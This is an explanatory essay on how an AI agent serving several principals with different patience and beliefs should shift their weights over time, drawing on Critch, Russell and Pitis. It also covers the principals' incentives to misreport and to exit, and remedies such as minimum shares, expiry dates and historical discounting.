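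The tax would also slow growth, because when output depends only on capital, every reduction in saving lowers the growth rate. With the 21% tax, Anna's wealth after 50 years would be about 35% of what it would have been without it. Trammell and Patel accept that such a tax is inefficient, and would be more inefficient than it is today, but they see hardly any other way to limit inequality.

They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidise small ones. People seem to care less about what their heirs receive than about their own future spending, and roughly half of what they leave is money they didn't live long enough to use. An inheritance tax should therefore discourage saving less than a tax paid during life would.

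In a note added in January 2026, Trammell discusses a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone. The tax wouldn't discourage saving, because the rate would be the same whenever people spent their money. If it took 30% of all spending and Ben couldn't borrow against his payments, he would always receive 15% of total consumption. But Anna would still end up with nearly all the capital and whatever political power came with it.

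Trammell and Patel also consider a minimum rate of spending for individuals, which would act directly on differences in patience. If everyone had to spend at least 5.13% of their wealth each year, Anna would have to spend as fast as Ben, and with equal returns her share would stop growing.

These measures are all harder to enforce if owners can move their capital abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one of them raises its tax, so the investor puts all new investment in the other. At an interest rate of 5%, it takes around a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country. Trammell and Patel point out that at 100%, it takes less than a year.

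## What follows for an AI agent with several principals

An AI agent might act for several principals. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the examples of a household robot shared by a family, an assistant shared by an office team, and a network protection system shared by several nations. Critch and Russell worry that if sharing looks unattractive, two nations that can't agree on a joint system's policy may race to build separate ones, leaving each less time to make its own safe. A Pareto-optimal policy makes sharing more attractive because it leaves no mutual gain unused. But if the principals differ in patience or beliefs, such a policy has to shift weight between them over time.

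### Betting on what the agent will see

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out how differences in belief shift the weights, and Critch and Russell later restated the result. In both papers' example, another Alice and Bob own a robot that is about to divide a cake. It can give the whole cake to either of them or split it in half. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green, though neither cares about the colour.

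If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. They can do better by betting. If the robot gives the cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet, because the cake's colour doesn't affect how it divides the cake. Once it sees the cake, it gives Alice everything if her weight is above two-thirds, gives Bob everything if her weight is below one-third, and splits it if her weight is in between.

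Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal agent must do two things.

1. It judges how good an action is for each principal by that principal's own beliefs.
2. It multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that this principal gave to what the agent has observed, taking the agent's own actions as given.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red. Alice gave red a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1, so her weight rises to 90%. The robot scores giving Alice the whole cake at 0.9 × 30 = 27 and an even split at 20, so she gets the cake. If they had been only 60% sure of their predictions, her weight would have risen to 60%, which is below two-thirds, and the robot would have split the cake. Both would also have preferred the split, because the bet would have been worth only 18 to each of them.

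The proof treats the two principals as two theories of the world. An imaginary coin toss, with odds set by the starting weights, decides whether Alice or Bob is right about both how the world works and what is worth pursuing. A policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it is the best policy for this gamble. As observations come in, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update the chance that the coin favoured Alice, just as wealth shares followed Bayes' rule in the market. Critch stresses that the coin is a fiction. Alice gets more after correctly predicting the colour of a cake because Bob agreed to the bet, not because her wishes have become more important.

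If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, they always assign the same probability to the observations, so the weights on their total utilities stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

The bet has the same drawback as bets between traders who disagree about a coin. Whatever the colour, one person gets 30 and the other nothing, so the total is 30 instead of the 40 from a split. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) calls agreement "spurious unanimity" when people reach it only because they disagree about both facts and values. Alice and Bob both favour the bet, but only because one of them is probably wrong.

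The result also assumes that each principal already knows what the other believes and still disagrees. This is unrealistic if Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't. Critch suggests that Alice might then give up some of her weight in exchange for his information. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) contains a further version of the theorem. Pitis objects that this version's outcome is worse for the group when the agent knows more than its principals. If the robot has good evidence that the cake is red, it would do better to tell them before they bet.

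### Patience and accuracy together

Critch and Russell don't discuss discount factors, and Pitis assumes everyone uses the same probabilities. Neither paper gives a rule for principals who differ in both their discount factors and their probabilities, but we can derive one from their results.

Critch and Russell allow each principal's utility to depend in any way on the whole course of events, so it can be a discounted total. In period t, the agent can no longer change the part of the total that comes from earlier periods. The rest equals βᵗ times the discounted utility from period t onward. The agent therefore weights principal i's utility from then on in proportion to

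λᵢ × βᵢᵗ × the probability that principal i gave to the observations so far

If the principals' probabilities are equal, only λβᵗ remains. This matches Pitis's result that a consistent agent multiplies each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor at every step. If the discount factors are equal, the formula reduces to Critch's rule. The discount and probability factors are also the two parts of the survival index.

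Suppose a company, a city and a foundation own a data centre, and an AI agent divides its computing time among them. Their discount factors are 0.90, 0.97 and 0.995 a year, and their starting weights are 60%, 30% and 10%. They have logarithmic utility and the same beliefs, so each owner's share of the computing time equals its effective weight.

| Year | Company | City | Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
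| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 10 | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| 20 | 22% | 50% | 28% |
| 50 | 2% | 45% | 53% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 19% | 81% |

The city overtakes the company after about nine years, and the foundation overtakes the city after about 43. The foundation has 90% of the computing time after about 130 years.

A small difference in accuracy could stop the foundation from gaining on the city. Suppose that in a typical year, the foundation gives the agent's observations, taken together, a probability 3% lower than the city does. The foundation's weight is then multiplied by about 0.995 × 0.97, or 0.965, each year, while the city's is multiplied by 0.97.

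An AI agent may make thousands of observations a day, and the rule counts them all, even those irrelevant to any decision. If one principal's model gives each observation a probability 1% higher on average than another's, the first principal's weight relative to the second's grows by a factor of about 21,000 after 1,000 observations. Anna's greater patience moves her weight relative to Ben's by only about 2% a year. Unless the principals agree on how the agent should interpret its data, differences in their models could therefore determine who controls the agent long before patience matters. They could prevent this by adopting a shared model or by betting only on a few questions they choose.

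### Discounting by the step

Economists usually treat a discount factor as a fact about someone's preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the discount factor is often a tuning parameter in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. A factor below 1 keeps the sum of an endless stream of rewards finite and helps the calculations converge. An engineer might choose 0.99 for one objective and 0.999 for another without meaning to say anything about patience.

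If these objectives belong to two principals with equal starting weights, the principal with the discount factor of 0.999 has nine times the other's weight after about 243 steps. That takes eight months if each step lasts a day, four hours if it lasts a minute, and four minutes if it lasts a second. Making the agent ten times faster without adjusting the discount factors makes the shift ten times faster.

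The principals can avoid this by stating their discount factors per year and converting them. Anna's 0.97 and Ben's 0.95 a year correspond to 0.99992 and 0.99986 a day. Rounding these to four decimal places would make both 0.9999 and erase the difference in patience. Pitis's rule also lets the discount factor depend on the action, so the agent can discount more after an action that takes a week than after one that takes a second.

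### What happens without commitment

In the cases so far, the agent has kept track of how the weights have changed. Pitis shows what can go wrong if it doesn't. His example concerns one person's competing aims, but those aims could equally belong to two principals.

Each day, the agent chooses between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 to the playful principal, whose discount factor is 0.5 a day. Work is worth 0.3 to the industrious principal, whose discount factor is 0.9. With equal starting weights, four plans have these totals.

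| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But if the agent solves the problem again tomorrow with equal weights, it gets the same answer and plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

A committed agent works on the second day because it has updated the weights to 0.5 for the playful principal and 0.9 for the industrious one. Play therefore scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and work scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.

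Pitis proves that this problem is general. If two plans are equally good for Alice but not for Bob, only Bob's preferences can decide between them, so the agent has to discount the future as Bob does. Likewise, if two plans are equally good for Bob but not for Alice, it has to discount as she does. A single unchanging set of preferences can't do both unless Alice and Bob have the same discount factor. The agent can solve the problem by storing one extra number per principal to record how much discounting has accumulated.

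Re-planning has a different effect when the principals divide a resource. *On Time-Consistent Policy Rules for Heterogeneous Discounting Programs* (Drugeon and Wigniolle, 2015) studies a planner that decides afresh in every period and foresees that it will do so again. Under this planner, two people who have equal weights and differ only in patience consume equal amounts forever, so the more patient one never comes to dominate.

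In one of their models, people have logarithmic utility and own capital that produces output in proportion to its amount. Re-planning then helps the impatient person, harms the patient one and lowers the pair's combined utility. If we apply the model's formulas to Anna and Ben with equal weights, Anna loses as much as if her consumption were 22% lower every year, while Ben gains as much as if his were 28% higher. The result isn't Pareto-optimal, because Anna and Ben could both benefit from swaps that it leaves out.

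Companies face the same problem when they pay dividends to shareholders who differ in patience. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) notes that a planner who averages the shareholders' discount functions will want to change the plan later.

An agent based on a large language model could easily start re-planning by accident. If its instructions give the company 60% of the weight and every session begins with those instructions, the company's weight returns to 60% each time. Adding an instruction to update the weights may not prevent this, because language models make mistakes even with fixed priorities. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on tasks with several users whose levels of authority the models knew. When requests conflicted, the rate at which GPT-5.6-Sol correctly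 carried out the right requests fell from 94% to 87%, and the rate for GLM-5.3 fell from 94% to 91%.

These tests involved a single response and no discounting, so they don't show how well a model would follow shifting weights for years. Other tests by Yang and colleagues suggest that performance can decline over a long interaction. Claude-Sonnet-5's score for protecting private information fell from 99.7% in the first round to 91.1% in the tenth. It would be safer for an ordinary program to calculate the weights and keep a record that every principal can check.

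### Reasons to lie about patience

The agent has to find out how patient its principals are, and they may have reasons to mislead it. Suppose Anna and Ben each have a starting weight of 50% on the original scale, whatever discount factors they report. If Ben is honest, his share of the fruit falls every year. If he claims to be as patient as Anna, he keeps 50 crates forever, which is worth as much to him as adding about 27% to his honest share every year. Claiming to be even more patient would get him still more. Everyone therefore has a reason to report the highest discount factor allowed. If they all do, the weights never change, and the agent can't arrange any of the swaps that would benefit them.

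If we base the starting weights on equal ownership instead, a higher reported discount factor brings a lower starting weight, so Ben gets less early fruit if he exaggerates his patience. Lying can still help, but much less. If Anna is honest, Ben's best lie is to report a discount rate of about 4.5% instead of 5.13%. He then asks to borrow less and gets better terms from Anna, which benefits him about as much as 0.6% more fruit every year. Anna, in turn, is tempted to seem less patient than she is.

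People can also lie about their beliefs. Suppose Alice knows that Bob will honestly tell the robot he is 90% sure of a green cake. If she pretends to have no idea about the colour, a red cake raises her weight to 83%, and she gets the whole cake. A green cake lowers her weight only to 36%, so the robot splits it. By her real beliefs, she expects 29 instead of 27. Bob expects 18, less than he would get from a simple split. Critch adds that principals may exaggerate how well they could do without the agreement to get a higher starting weight.

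*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to rule out such lies in systems that learn from people who compare examples of an AI's behaviour. With existing methods, a single dishonest person can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. But any method that makes honesty everyone's best strategy can achieve only 1/k of the best possible total benefit for k people in the worst case.

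These are worst cases, and Kleine Buening and colleagues get much better results under extra assumptions. They take the median of the reports, which limits the effect of any one extreme report, and make cautious estimates where data are scarce. Their method is then approximately strategyproof and approaches the best policy as the numbers of people and examples grow. However, they study what people want rather than how patient they are. Using a median discount factor would also lose the gains here, which come from treating principals of different patience differently.

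Another approach is to watch what principals choose when they bear the consequences. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that first watches several people choose for themselves and then acts for all of them. Someone who makes a misleading choice has to live with the result, which reduces the temptation to mislead. In a follow-up, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that people reveal their preferences honestly if they earn a large enough part of the total reward through their own actions.

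An agent could apply this to patience by looking at how its principals save and borrow. If Ben takes out loans at 10% interest to pay for holidays, he will struggle to pass as patient. Bahmani and colleagues also cite recent work on inferring a person's discount factor by changing the rewards they face and watching how they respond. But a principal who knows the agent is watching can behave patiently for a while if the agreement matters much more to them than the loans.

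### Leaving after the early benefits

A less patient principal gets most of its benefits early, so it is tempted to leave before its later losses. Suppose Anna and Ben each own half of the orchard and agree to trade, so that Ben starts with 62.5 crates a year. If he can later leave and take half of the trees with him, he will want to after only four years. At that point he is still getting about 60 crates a year, but keeping 50 forever is worth more to him than a share that will go on shrinking. If he can instead demand a new bargain between equal owners, he will want one after the first year.

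If Anna foresees this, she won't lend to him. They will each eat 50 crates a year and miss the gains from trade. A promise to share efficiently is therefore worth little unless something makes the parties keep it.

The same is true of bets. Once the robot has seen a red cake, Bob would gain 20 by insisting on an even split. Critch and Russell acknowledge that their approach produces successful agreements only if the principals are still willing to honour them after the implicit bets are settled.

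Anna can protect herself by taking ownership of some of Ben's trees as he borrows. If he leaves, he takes only the trees he still owns. An AI agent could keep a similar record for the data centre, so that a departing company gets a payment based on its remaining claims rather than its original 60%. This arrangement doesn't reduce efficiency, but somebody has to enforce it. A court could do that for companies, but two nations may have no authority above them.

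Critch and Russell assume the principals choose a policy once, and leave for future work the case in which the principals keep some control over the agent. That control matters because if Ben can change the agent's instructions on his own, he can restore his original weight whenever he likes. Requiring both principals to approve every change prevents this.

A right to switch the agent off can weaken that protection. Suppose Anna and Ben each eat half of the harvest while the agent is off. After about 25 years, the agent gives Ben fewer than 50 crates, so he gains from switching it off or threatening to. The principals may still want an off switch for safety. They could remove this incentive by agreeing in advance that the existing division continues during any pause.

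Disputes are harder to settle when each principal has its own agent. *MPAC* (2026), which proposes a protocol for such agents, notes that nobody may have the authority to decide. The principals have to agree among themselves, follow an arbitration policy they chose earlier, or turn to an arbiter they all accept. If their plan depends on shifting weights, they would do best to choose the policy or arbiter at the start, before anyone has received their early benefits.

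### Guaranteed minimum shares

Principals may not want the most patient of them to take over completely, even if the original plan is efficient. They may want to protect their successors, or doubt that the discount factors are right. One solution is to guarantee everyone a minimum.

Suppose Anna and Ben trade as equal owners, but Ben's share can never fall below 20 crates a year. The guarantee takes effect after about 91 years. Judged from the start, it is as bad for Anna as losing 0.5% of her fruit every year, and as good for Ben as getting 0.3% more. Both would prefer to replace the guarantee with some extra early fruit for Ben, so the plan is no longer Pareto-optimal. But the loss is small because it comes so late, and Ben's successors get 20 crates a year instead of almost nothing.

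This guarantee doesn't stop Ben from wanting to leave after four years. His minimum would have to be 50 crates to prevent that, which would rule out all the trades.

When principals share a decision, a guaranteed minimum weight can cause the same trouble as in the work-and-play example. Suppose Bob's weight in the hotel decision can never fall below 30%. He gains 2.5 times as much from a year's delay as Alice loses, so an agent that plans to expand next year will put it off every year and never expand. Their total then falls from 14.11 to 13.50. With a minimum of 25%, they would still expand in year 2. Anyone who sets such a minimum should first check which decisions it will change.

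### Expiry dates and fresh bargains

An agreement can also expire, or the principals can agree to renegotiate at fixed dates. The table shows what happens if Anna and Ben settle all their debts at each date and start again as equal owners. The gains are measured in extra fruit every year, relative to splitting the fruit evenly forever.

| Fresh bargain | Ben's gain | Anna's gain | Ben's lowest share |
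|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 years | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 47% |
| Every 30 years | 0.4% | 0.4% | 41% |
| Every 100 years | about 2.5% | about 2% | 17% |
| Never | nearly 4% | nearly 3% | tends to 0% |

Renegotiating every 30 years protects Ben's successors well, but it removes about nine-tenths of the gains, because Ben can borrow only what he can repay before the next date, and over 30 years his and Anna's preferences don't diverge very much. A minimum of 20 crates protects his successors less but preserves far more of the gains. If Anna and Ben care mainly about efficiency and want to prevent only extreme outcomes, the minimum is the better choice.

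Expiry dates can also discourage long-term investment. Suppose a project costs $1 million and returns $0.2 million a year. With four years left, an agent that counts only what happens before the expiry date will reject it, even though the project would pay for itself in the fifth year. The principals can avoid this by telling the agent how to value what it leaves behind, but they then have to agree on that value.

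For shared decisions, Pitis suggests letting the agent commit to a plan for a fixed number of steps before it resets the weights. In the work-and-play example, the agent then plays once after every reset. Each reset loses only one day of work, so resets do little harm here if they are far enough apart. Judged from the start, the plan is worth 3.04 with resets every 10 days and 3.19 with resets every 30 days, compared with 3.20 for full commitment. Resetting every day would bring back endless play.

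Pitis prefers a gradual version, which he calls *historical discounting*. At each step, the agent mixes the weights it has built up with fresh starting weights. A number η between 0 and 1 sets how much of the built-up weights it keeps. The agent is fully committed when η = 1 and starts afresh at every step when η = 0.

He tests this in a version of the example in which tastes change. Over the first ten steps, the preference shifts from playing every day to playing once every ten days. A fully committed agent ignores the change and works forever after the first day. An agent with η = 0.98 works for 50 steps and then adopts the new pattern. By the original preferences, its behavior is worth 3.198, almost as much as the 3.200 from full commitment. An agent with η = 0.5 adapts much sooner, but the value falls to 2.932.

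Historical discounting also prevents complete dominance. If Anna and Ben start with equal weights, the agent updates once a year and its own discount factor equals Anna's, then Ben's weight settles at about 33% with η = 0.98 and about 16% with η = 0.995. Choosing η therefore means deciding how much influence to give later principals who had no part in the original agreement.
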